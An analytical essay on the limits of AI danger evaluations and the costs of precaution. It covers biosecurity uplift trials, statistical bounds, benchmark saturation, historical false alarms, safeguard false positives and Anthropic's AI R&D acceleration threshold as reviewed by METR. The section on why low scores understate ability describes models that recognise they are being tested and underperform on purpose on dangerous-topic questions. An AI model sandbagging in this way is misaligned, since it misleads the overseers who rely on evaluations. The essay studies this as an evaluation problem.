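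*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Professional scientists seem to have had a similar experience. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

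The two trials also measured success differently. To complete the core workflow, a participant had to succeed at three tasks, so help with one might not affect the result if the person failed another. Only 12 of the 77 people with models finished the DNA assembly task, so most of the group could not have completed the workflow however much the models helped with growing cells. On a set of separate questions, by contrast, each correct answer adds to the score even if the person gets others wrong.

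The fourfold figure describes a rise in accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, according to the online commentary *Novice Uplift?*. The ratio of these rounded rates is closer to three than four, and most answers were still wrong. Only ten people received the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without models, so the trial is weaker evidence about novices in general than its narrow interval suggests.

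People can also fail to get a good answer out of a model that is able to give one, even when the work is entirely digital. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK tried to work out what was wrong with a patient. Models do well on medical benchmarks, yet people did better with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The whole task took place on a screen, so a lack of manual skill cannot explain the result.

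### What has changed since mid-2025

Participants' conversations with the models give a more worrying explanation of Active Site's result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and method for joining them, which is a purely computational problem.

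The original analysis may have overstated how many people failed at the bench. It counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12, or 21%, succeeded. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method on their last attempt, so the success rate for the physical step could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

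If correct advice had raised the success rate of all 60 people who requested materials to 41%, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly were probably also more careful in the laboratory. Still, bad advice explains much of what looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find greater uplift, though better advice does not guarantee it.

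*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Active Site's study supports this for one skill, since many novices succeeded at growing cells. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry a single virus through the whole process.

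Newer trials have mostly tested trained people on written work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, while the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

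This trial was far smaller than Active Site's but still reached significance, partly because counting errors gives more information about each person than recording whether they finished. Nobody wrote a protocol without a critical error, and the average was well above 1.8 errors, the threshold below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. The model therefore fell short of Anthropic's criterion even though the comparison showed clear uplift, and a reader who saw only one of these results could draw the opposite conclusion from a reader who saw only the other.

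In September, Anthropic described an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using models, devised ways to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without the model, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it concerns how much models help people who already have training, which Active Site did not test. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run than trials with novices.

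### No successes in 100 tries

Many evaluations have no comparison group. The evaluator gives a model a dangerous task many times and counts its successes. If the model never succeeds, the evaluator can still calculate how high its true success rate might be.

Suppose the model succeeds with probability p on each try. The chance of no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

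(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 100 runs without a success, it gives an upper bound of 3/100, or 3%. The exact figure is 2.95%.

Whether a 3% success rate is reassuring depends on how often people can try. An attacker who can cheaply use a model to try to break into a computer system 100 times, with a 3% chance each time, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. People trying to make a pathogen can't try as often, because each failed attempt takes much more time and money. To show that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a success.

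Small human trials give much looser bounds. None of the 12 biologists using Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 25% by the rule of three (3/12), or 22% if calculated exactly. The trial therefore could not rule out that one in five such biologists would succeed.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 100 runs are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the evaluator has only ten independent results and the bound is about 30%. More importantly, the rule bounds the success rate only under the conditions of the test. If attackers can get better performance from the model than the evaluators did, more runs would not correct for the difference.

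### Why a low score can understate ability

Weak elicitation is the most common reason an evaluation underestimates a model. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked each to decide what to do next. The best agents met only about 41% of the grading criteria, but when the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed they had the relevant knowledge. An evaluator who hadn't tried the hint would have underestimated what the models could do for a user who knew what to ask.

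Novices often fail to get a model's best answers, so trials with novices measure their skill at using the model as well as the model's ability. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a model can often diagnose a problem from a photograph. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more successful at growing cells, which is a reason to doubt that simply encouraging people to use the models more would have changed the result.

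Safety training can also lower scores. Anthropic found that refusals depressed Claude Mythos 5.1's results on several biological tests, so it used scores from an earlier version without the safeguards. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small share of dangerous tasks, though Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. Counting refusals as failures is useful for measuring how well the safeguards work, but it does not show what the model could do if someone got around them.

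An evaluation can also miss a capability if the model recognises that it is being tested and underperforms. Researchers have shown that people can prompt or train models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while answering other questions normally. A model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it, for example if training rewarded it for appearing harmless. Larger samples do not help, because the model would underperform in every run. Evaluators can look for signs of this, such as failing easy questions while passing harder ones, or train the model further on similar tasks to draw out hidden ability, but neither method can prove that nothing remains hidden.

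Finally, people build better tools after the test. Several months after the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a cybersecurity team at Google connected it to specialised debugging software. This raised its scores on a set of hacking tasks from 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task, without any change to the model. A developer that relies on a low score therefore needs either a margin for later improvements or a plan to repeat the test.

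### OpenAI's o1-preview tests

In 2024, before working on the Active Site trial, Righetti criticised an early example of these problems. OpenAI had just released o1-preview. OpenAI said the model could help experts plan a biological attack but could not meaningfully help novices, because they would need hands-on skills that a model could not replace. If OpenAI had found that the model could help novices, its policy would have required stronger safeguards before release. It was developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos, but it released the model before that test was finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

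Righetti argued in Planned Obsolescence, an online newsletter, that such tests support a claim of safety only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in laboratory procedures | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Obscure practical knowledge about pathogens | 69% (near-final version) | Not reported |
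| Planning how to copy and combine DNA | 39% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialist software |

The model matched the experts on the first of these tests. OpenAI gave no expert score for the pathogen test, so nobody could say whether the model's 69% was a failure. Only the DNA test showed a clear gap. It had just 41 questions, but a 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 26% to 55%, so chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap. The experts had software that the model lacked, and they could break each problem into parts. Those advantages could explain the gap, although the model's score did not clearly improve when the US AI Safety Institute later gave it such software. The test was also harder than some of the work an attacker would need to do, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice.

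Righetti concluded that the tests did not settle whether o1-preview could help novices, and doubted that OpenAI knew either. OpenAI was probably right about the model, since stronger models had no large effect in the 2025 laboratory trial. But OpenAI did not have that evidence when it released o1-preview, and its own test results would have been much the same if it had been wrong.

### When every model passes

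Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so few of these benchmarks can still rule out danger. Mythos 5.1 scores 58% on a test of practical virology problems, where experts average 22%. Anthropic's tests of AI research ability had the same problem. By April 2026, its models exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them, and Anthropic acknowledged that the tests no longer provided evidence that a model was below the dangerous level.

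A saturated test is one that nearly every model passes, including harmless ones. The table shows what happens to a 5% prior probability of danger after three hypothetical tests.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched to the danger | 99% | 10% | 34% | 0.06% |
| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
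| Too hard | 10% | 1% | 34% | 4.6% |

Passing a saturated test barely changes the probability that a model is dangerous, so a pass doesn't prove danger. In the Active Site trial, for example, novices with access to o3 and other leading models gained little in the laboratory, even though o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. A saturated test does leave the developer with little chance of a failing result, which would have been reassuring.

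Writing harder questions does not necessarily bring that chance back. A model that fails the hardest test in the table is almost as likely to be dangerous as it was before the test, because most dangerous models would fail it too. Current agents do badly on the test by Reilly and colleagues, for example, but it involves choosing the next experiment in a drug discovery project, which may be harder than following a known procedure to make a pathogen. As models improve, fewer written tests are both easy enough for any dangerous model to pass and hard enough for the model in question to fail. Developers must then either run slow laboratory trials or apply safeguards without knowing whether the model needs them. Anthropic applied safeguards to Mythos 5.1 even though it found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with basic training make known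 weapons.

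## How often precaution proves mistaken, and at what cost

A developer that adds safeguards without knowing whether its model needs them will sometimes add unnecessary ones. People who want strong evidence before acting tend to think such mistakes are common and serious, while people who favour precaution tend to think they are rare and minor.

The frequency of false alarms does not by itself show whether precaution is justified. Under the cost rule, a developer whose threshold for acting is a 1% chance of danger should act on a finding that carries a 2% chance, even though 98% of such actions will be false alarms. But the rule also requires a realistic estimate of the loss from each false alarm.

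### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) tested the claim that cautious regulators often overreact. They wrote it for the European Environment Agency, whose earlier volume of case studies had covered only missed dangers. The editors of that volume had asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and assembled 88 cases that someone had called overreactions.

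A case counted as a genuine false alarm if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
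| Critics looked at only one of several harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four false alarms was a US warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to apply to humans. The others were the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, the US regulator's reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because of a crop disease that then did less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers.

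That result is partly due to the definition. Scientists can rarely show that something is harmless, so most mistaken precautions will stay in the unsettled group. Rosiglitazone would probably be there too. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on all of them, there would be 20 false alarms instead of four. The definition also excludes heavy regulation of real but small risks, which is much of what critics complain about.

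In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the work labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The published list somewhat supports this objection, since it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

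The sample is also a problem, because most of the cases came from a handful of books by critics of regulation. Few of their examples held up, which shows that the critics chose badly even though they were looking for mistakes. But such books are unlikely to mention a useful product that a cautious regulator quietly kept off the market. The review therefore can't show what share of precautions are mistaken, because that would require a list of precautions that includes those nobody complained about.

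### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. The US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), an account by two of the officials in charge, quotes the memo that proposed the campaign. The memo's rationale was that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

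There was a financial case for vaccination. The program's budget was $137 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, it would save $1.95 billion, so the program was worth funding if the probability of a pandemic was above about 7% (137/1,950).

The pandemic never came, and in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, officials stopped the campaign because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They had 107 reports, including six deaths, and the rate among vaccinated people appeared to be at least five times the rate among the unvaccinated. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Hansen and Tickner's figures imply a total cost of roughly $225 million, which would raise the break-even probability to about 12%, not counting the deaths.

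A decision to act can be reasonable even if the alarm proves false. The better criticism is that the government vaccinated people without waiting for a clearer sign of a pandemic, although one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until then. Manufacturing had to start promptly because the vaccine grew in fertilised eggs, and the industry was about to slaughter the roosters needed to produce them and would then have needed months to restart. The injections could have been delayed, and they carried a medical risk that nobody could reverse.

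Officials rejected storing the vaccine because distributing it would take too long. In 1957 a pandemic had arrived early, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses. This objection was serious in March but weaker by the autumn, when the injections began, because monitoring had found no sign of the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix and a British experiment on six volunteers had produced only minor symptoms.

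Sencer and Millar still believe it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves debate. Sencer lost his job as director of the Center for Disease Control over the campaign's failure.

### GPT-2

GPT-2, an early language model, is the AI case that people most often cite as a false alarm. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would release only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam or abuse in bulk. It did not predict a catastrophe, and it admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision" to withhold the full model.

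Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic researchers in the field reacted mostly negatively. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then, respondents to a survey by Cornell researchers had rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the version half its size (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). Extremism researchers had shown that people could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and other groups had already released larger models.

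The absence of misuse was weak evidence at that point, since the public had only had the smaller versions. But the full model has been freely available ever since, and people remember it for the dispute rather than for any harm. The concern was probably a false alarm about this model, even if it was justified for later ones. Acting on it also did little damage, since researchers waited nine months for the largest version and OpenAI could have shortened the wait at any time.

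### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Anthropic kept the model from the general public because it saw a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and had launched without causing a disaster.

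Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes the model as a step up, with significant gains on multi-stage simulated attacks.

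The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it produced fewer false reports and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

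The evidence supports one half of Anthropic's claim well and leaves the other half open. This helps the sceptics less than it may seem to, because an attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it. If older models were already good at finding flaws, exploitation was the harder step, which is where Mythos Preview improved most.

Nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered a version with some of those safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The public release therefore does not show that the restriction was a mistake. The delay had also given software companies time to fix flaws, though nobody knows how many attacks this prevented. For fixing flaws, it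 hardly matters whether companies found them because of a better model or a bigger budget.

### What safeguards cost

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Nearly all of them probably were. If the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 is a real attempt at misuse, then 39 of every 40 sessions they interrupt are harmless, even if they catch every attempt.

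Each interruption typically does little harm, since the user usually gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, but some users are affected much more than others. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer were going to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could lose much of the benefit of the new model while a novelist noticed nothing. When Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In October the company expanded a scheme that gives vetted security professionals access with fewer blocks, which reduces the harm from false alarms without weakening the protection against unvetted users.

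Safeguards can also make evidence harder to gather. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. A developer can avoid most of this problem by giving trusted testers an unfiltered version.

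The computing overhead of safeguards depends on how much a developer checks. Claude Opus 4's classifiers added a moderate amount, and OpenAI's closer monitoring added roughly 20% in August 2026. Safeguards also take people away from other work. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch.

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on filters, but it can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its latest open model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi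 K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, for defenders as well as attackers. They also provided little protection, because attackers could download DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, so the cuts left it competitive at general programming, even if they weakened it somewhat.

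### Lost credibility

Hospital monitors sound so many needless alarms that staff can start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Governments and the public could likewise start to ignore developers' warnings if developers repeatedly warn about dangers that don't appear.

A simple model shows how fast false alarms could reduce trust. Suppose an official thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable, meaning half of its warnings are correct, or alarmist, meaning one in ten are. The official gives the first warning a 30% chance of being correct. After three false alarms, the probability that the developer is reliable drops from 50% to 15%, and the official gives the fourth warning only a 16% chance of being correct.

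Trust falls much more slowly if the developer states a probability. Suppose the developer puts the chance of danger at 10% each time, and the official thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After three cases in which no danger appears, the official's confidence in the developer falls only from 50% to 43%, because even if the 10% estimate is correct, no danger should appear in nine cases out of ten. This is another reason to follow Jeffrey's advice and report probabilities.

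The historical evidence for lasting damage is mostly anecdotal. Discover Magazine's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes the judgement that the vaccination campaign "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". But the vaccine also had a suspected side effect, the press wrongly blamed it for deaths, and manufacturers publicly demanded protection from lawsuits. A harmless vaccine might have done much less damage to public trust, even though the pandemic never arrived.

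Some experts were suspicious of OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Mythos announcement met similar suspicion seven years later, but major technology companies joined Project Glasswing at once, so the earlier scepticism did not stop those with the most to lose from acting. They had access to the model and could check the claim themselves, and allowing such checks is probably a developer's best protection against being ignored.

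### Ground ceded to less careful developers

Anthropic's main argument against pausing unilaterally is that less careful rivals would take the lead. The same argument applies to any precaution that holds a model back, and its strength depends heavily on how long the precaution lasts compared with the developer's lead over those rivals.

The Mythos restriction lasted nine weeks. Epoch AI's best estimate put the model seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, and the low end of its range was three months. That doesn't establish a lead over every competitor, but GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at exploitation. On this evidence, Anthropic could restrict the model for nine weeks without losing its lead. A year-long restriction would probably have outlasted that lead. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading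 closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

Caution may not have caused that narrowing. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, releasing Fable helped Moonshot catch up, and withholding it would have preserved more of Anthropic's lead.

Other groups released models larger than GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release, so withholding the model gained only a few months. But the Allen Institute adopted a staged release for its own model, Grover, and Moonshot's cuts in 2026 show that a developer under heavy competitive pressure may still give up some ability for safety. Rivals sometimes copy a precaution, especially one that requires little sacrifice, but there is much less reason to expect them to copy a long halt.

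### Why a successful precaution looks like a mistake

When a developer restricts a model and no harm follows, the restriction may have worked or the model may have been harmless. Critics of environmental regulation have listed acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner found that both were real. Someone who sees only that the ozone layer survived could easily conclude that it never needed protection.

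Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that safeguards would prevent the harm nine times out of ten. After a year with safeguards and no harm, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 9.1%. Without safeguards, if a dangerous model had an 80% chance of causing visible harm during the year, a year without harm would lower the chance to 2.2%. The better the precaution works, the less anyone learns from the absence of harm. A year without harm therefore does not show that the safeguards worked, as a developer might claim, or that they were unnecessary, as a critic might.

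To tell an unnecessary precaution from one that prevented harm, people need to see what happens where the precaution is absent. The swine flu vaccination campaign could be recognised as a false alarm because the virus did not spread that winter in any country, including those that had vaccinated no one. An AI developer can count the misuse attempts its filters block, run a sample of those requests on an unfiltered copy in a secure setting, and have specialists judge whether the answers would have helped with the misuse.

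## Whether forecasts and trends can justify action

Developers also have to make decisions about models they have not finished training. People disagree about whether a developer should act on what it expects those models to do or wait until it has tested them. Anthropic has faced this choice publicly, because one of its capability thresholds concerns the pace of AI progress as well as the ability of a single model.

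The worry is that each model will help build the next one faster, until people can no longer follow the work. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own operations as it uses Claude to speed them up.

### How Anthropic defines a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice a baseline pace, with two years' worth of progress in one year.

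The new pace of progress must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling each researcher's output, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

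The word "expect" in Anthropic's threshold can change whether a company has crossed it. Suppose a company's models are improving at 1.8 times the baseline pace, and its unfinished work suggests the pace will reach 2.2 times within a few months. The company would be below the threshold if only observations counted, but could already be past it under Anthropic's wording.

### From the February report to a factor of 1.97

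In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic had struggled to rule out an earlier research threshold for Opus 4.6. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

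METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6. METR had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field. This evidence was reassuring only because the model turned out to be weak at independent research. If it had been strong, people would have found out the same way, after it was already in use.

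METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which change before the outcome people care about. Benchmark scores lag behind research, because an idea can affect a score only after someone has built it into a model and tested it. The rate at which researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing power should change sooner.

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and systems, and that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". A security blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic was now less confident in this rating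 because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

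Calling 1.97 "less than a factor of 2" is accurate but misleading when the threshold is 2 and the uncertainty is far larger than 0.03. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

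People can think a claim is probably false and still give it a 30% or 40% chance. When Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its inability to rule out a dangerous ability was reason enough. By that standard, a private admission that the company had plausibly passed the threshold would have justified action in August.

METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the last day the August report covered. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called even the one-month gap before Anthropic published the report "quite a while", though he thought it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

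### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a more detailed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the evaluators worked. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The team did not use the unreleased models or ask to use them.

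Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

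That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the analyst's choices, such as which models to include and how to treat the difficulty of the tasks. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an online commenter redrew METR's graph with several other trend lines. One of them, which fitted the data quite well, showed a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a smaller increase in pace.

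| Analysis of the index | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR, with other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

Even METR's main analysis does not show whether the pace had doubled. The whole interval is above 1, so someone who requires statistical significance should accept that progress had sped up, but not that it had doubled. The interval does not rule out a doubling either, because it extends to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution with half the probability on each side of 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2.

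METR's baseline also differs from Anthropic's. METR used the average pace over 19 months and warned that this may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company's fastest sustained pace without AI's help was 20% above that average, progress would have to reach 2.4 times the average to count as a doubling under Anthropic's baseline.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace rose by 90% and AI supplied 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's wording requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

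The evaluators found no bottleneck that would obviously stop progress from speeding up further, but their evidence came mostly from tasks that a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. Deciding which experiment to run next is one such task and a large part of research.

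### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR choose its own methods and reach its own conclusions, but kept the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts covered intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic allowed METR to tell readers that the cuts existed and which kinds of evidence they affected.

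Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors move faster. His argument also has some merit on safety grounds, since a company worried about the pace of AI shouldn't publish information that could increase it.

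The cuts affected leading indicators most. A benchmark score reveals little about how a developer achieved it, so Anthropic can publish scores fairly safely. A measure of which research methods are working is more useful to a competitor, but it is also what someone would need to see an acceleration coming. The public is therefore left mainly with lagging indicators.

METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so publishing everything would not have settled the dispute. It would, however, have let outsiders debate those interpretations instead of relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is one reason it matters who reviews such claims and on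 what terms.

### Cotra's case that the threshold had already been passed

On 6 November, a day after METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She reasoned that Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubled pace that AI plausibly explains, and that METR had found that the pace had about doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

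Cotra also estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the developer uses that power. If each factor had contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

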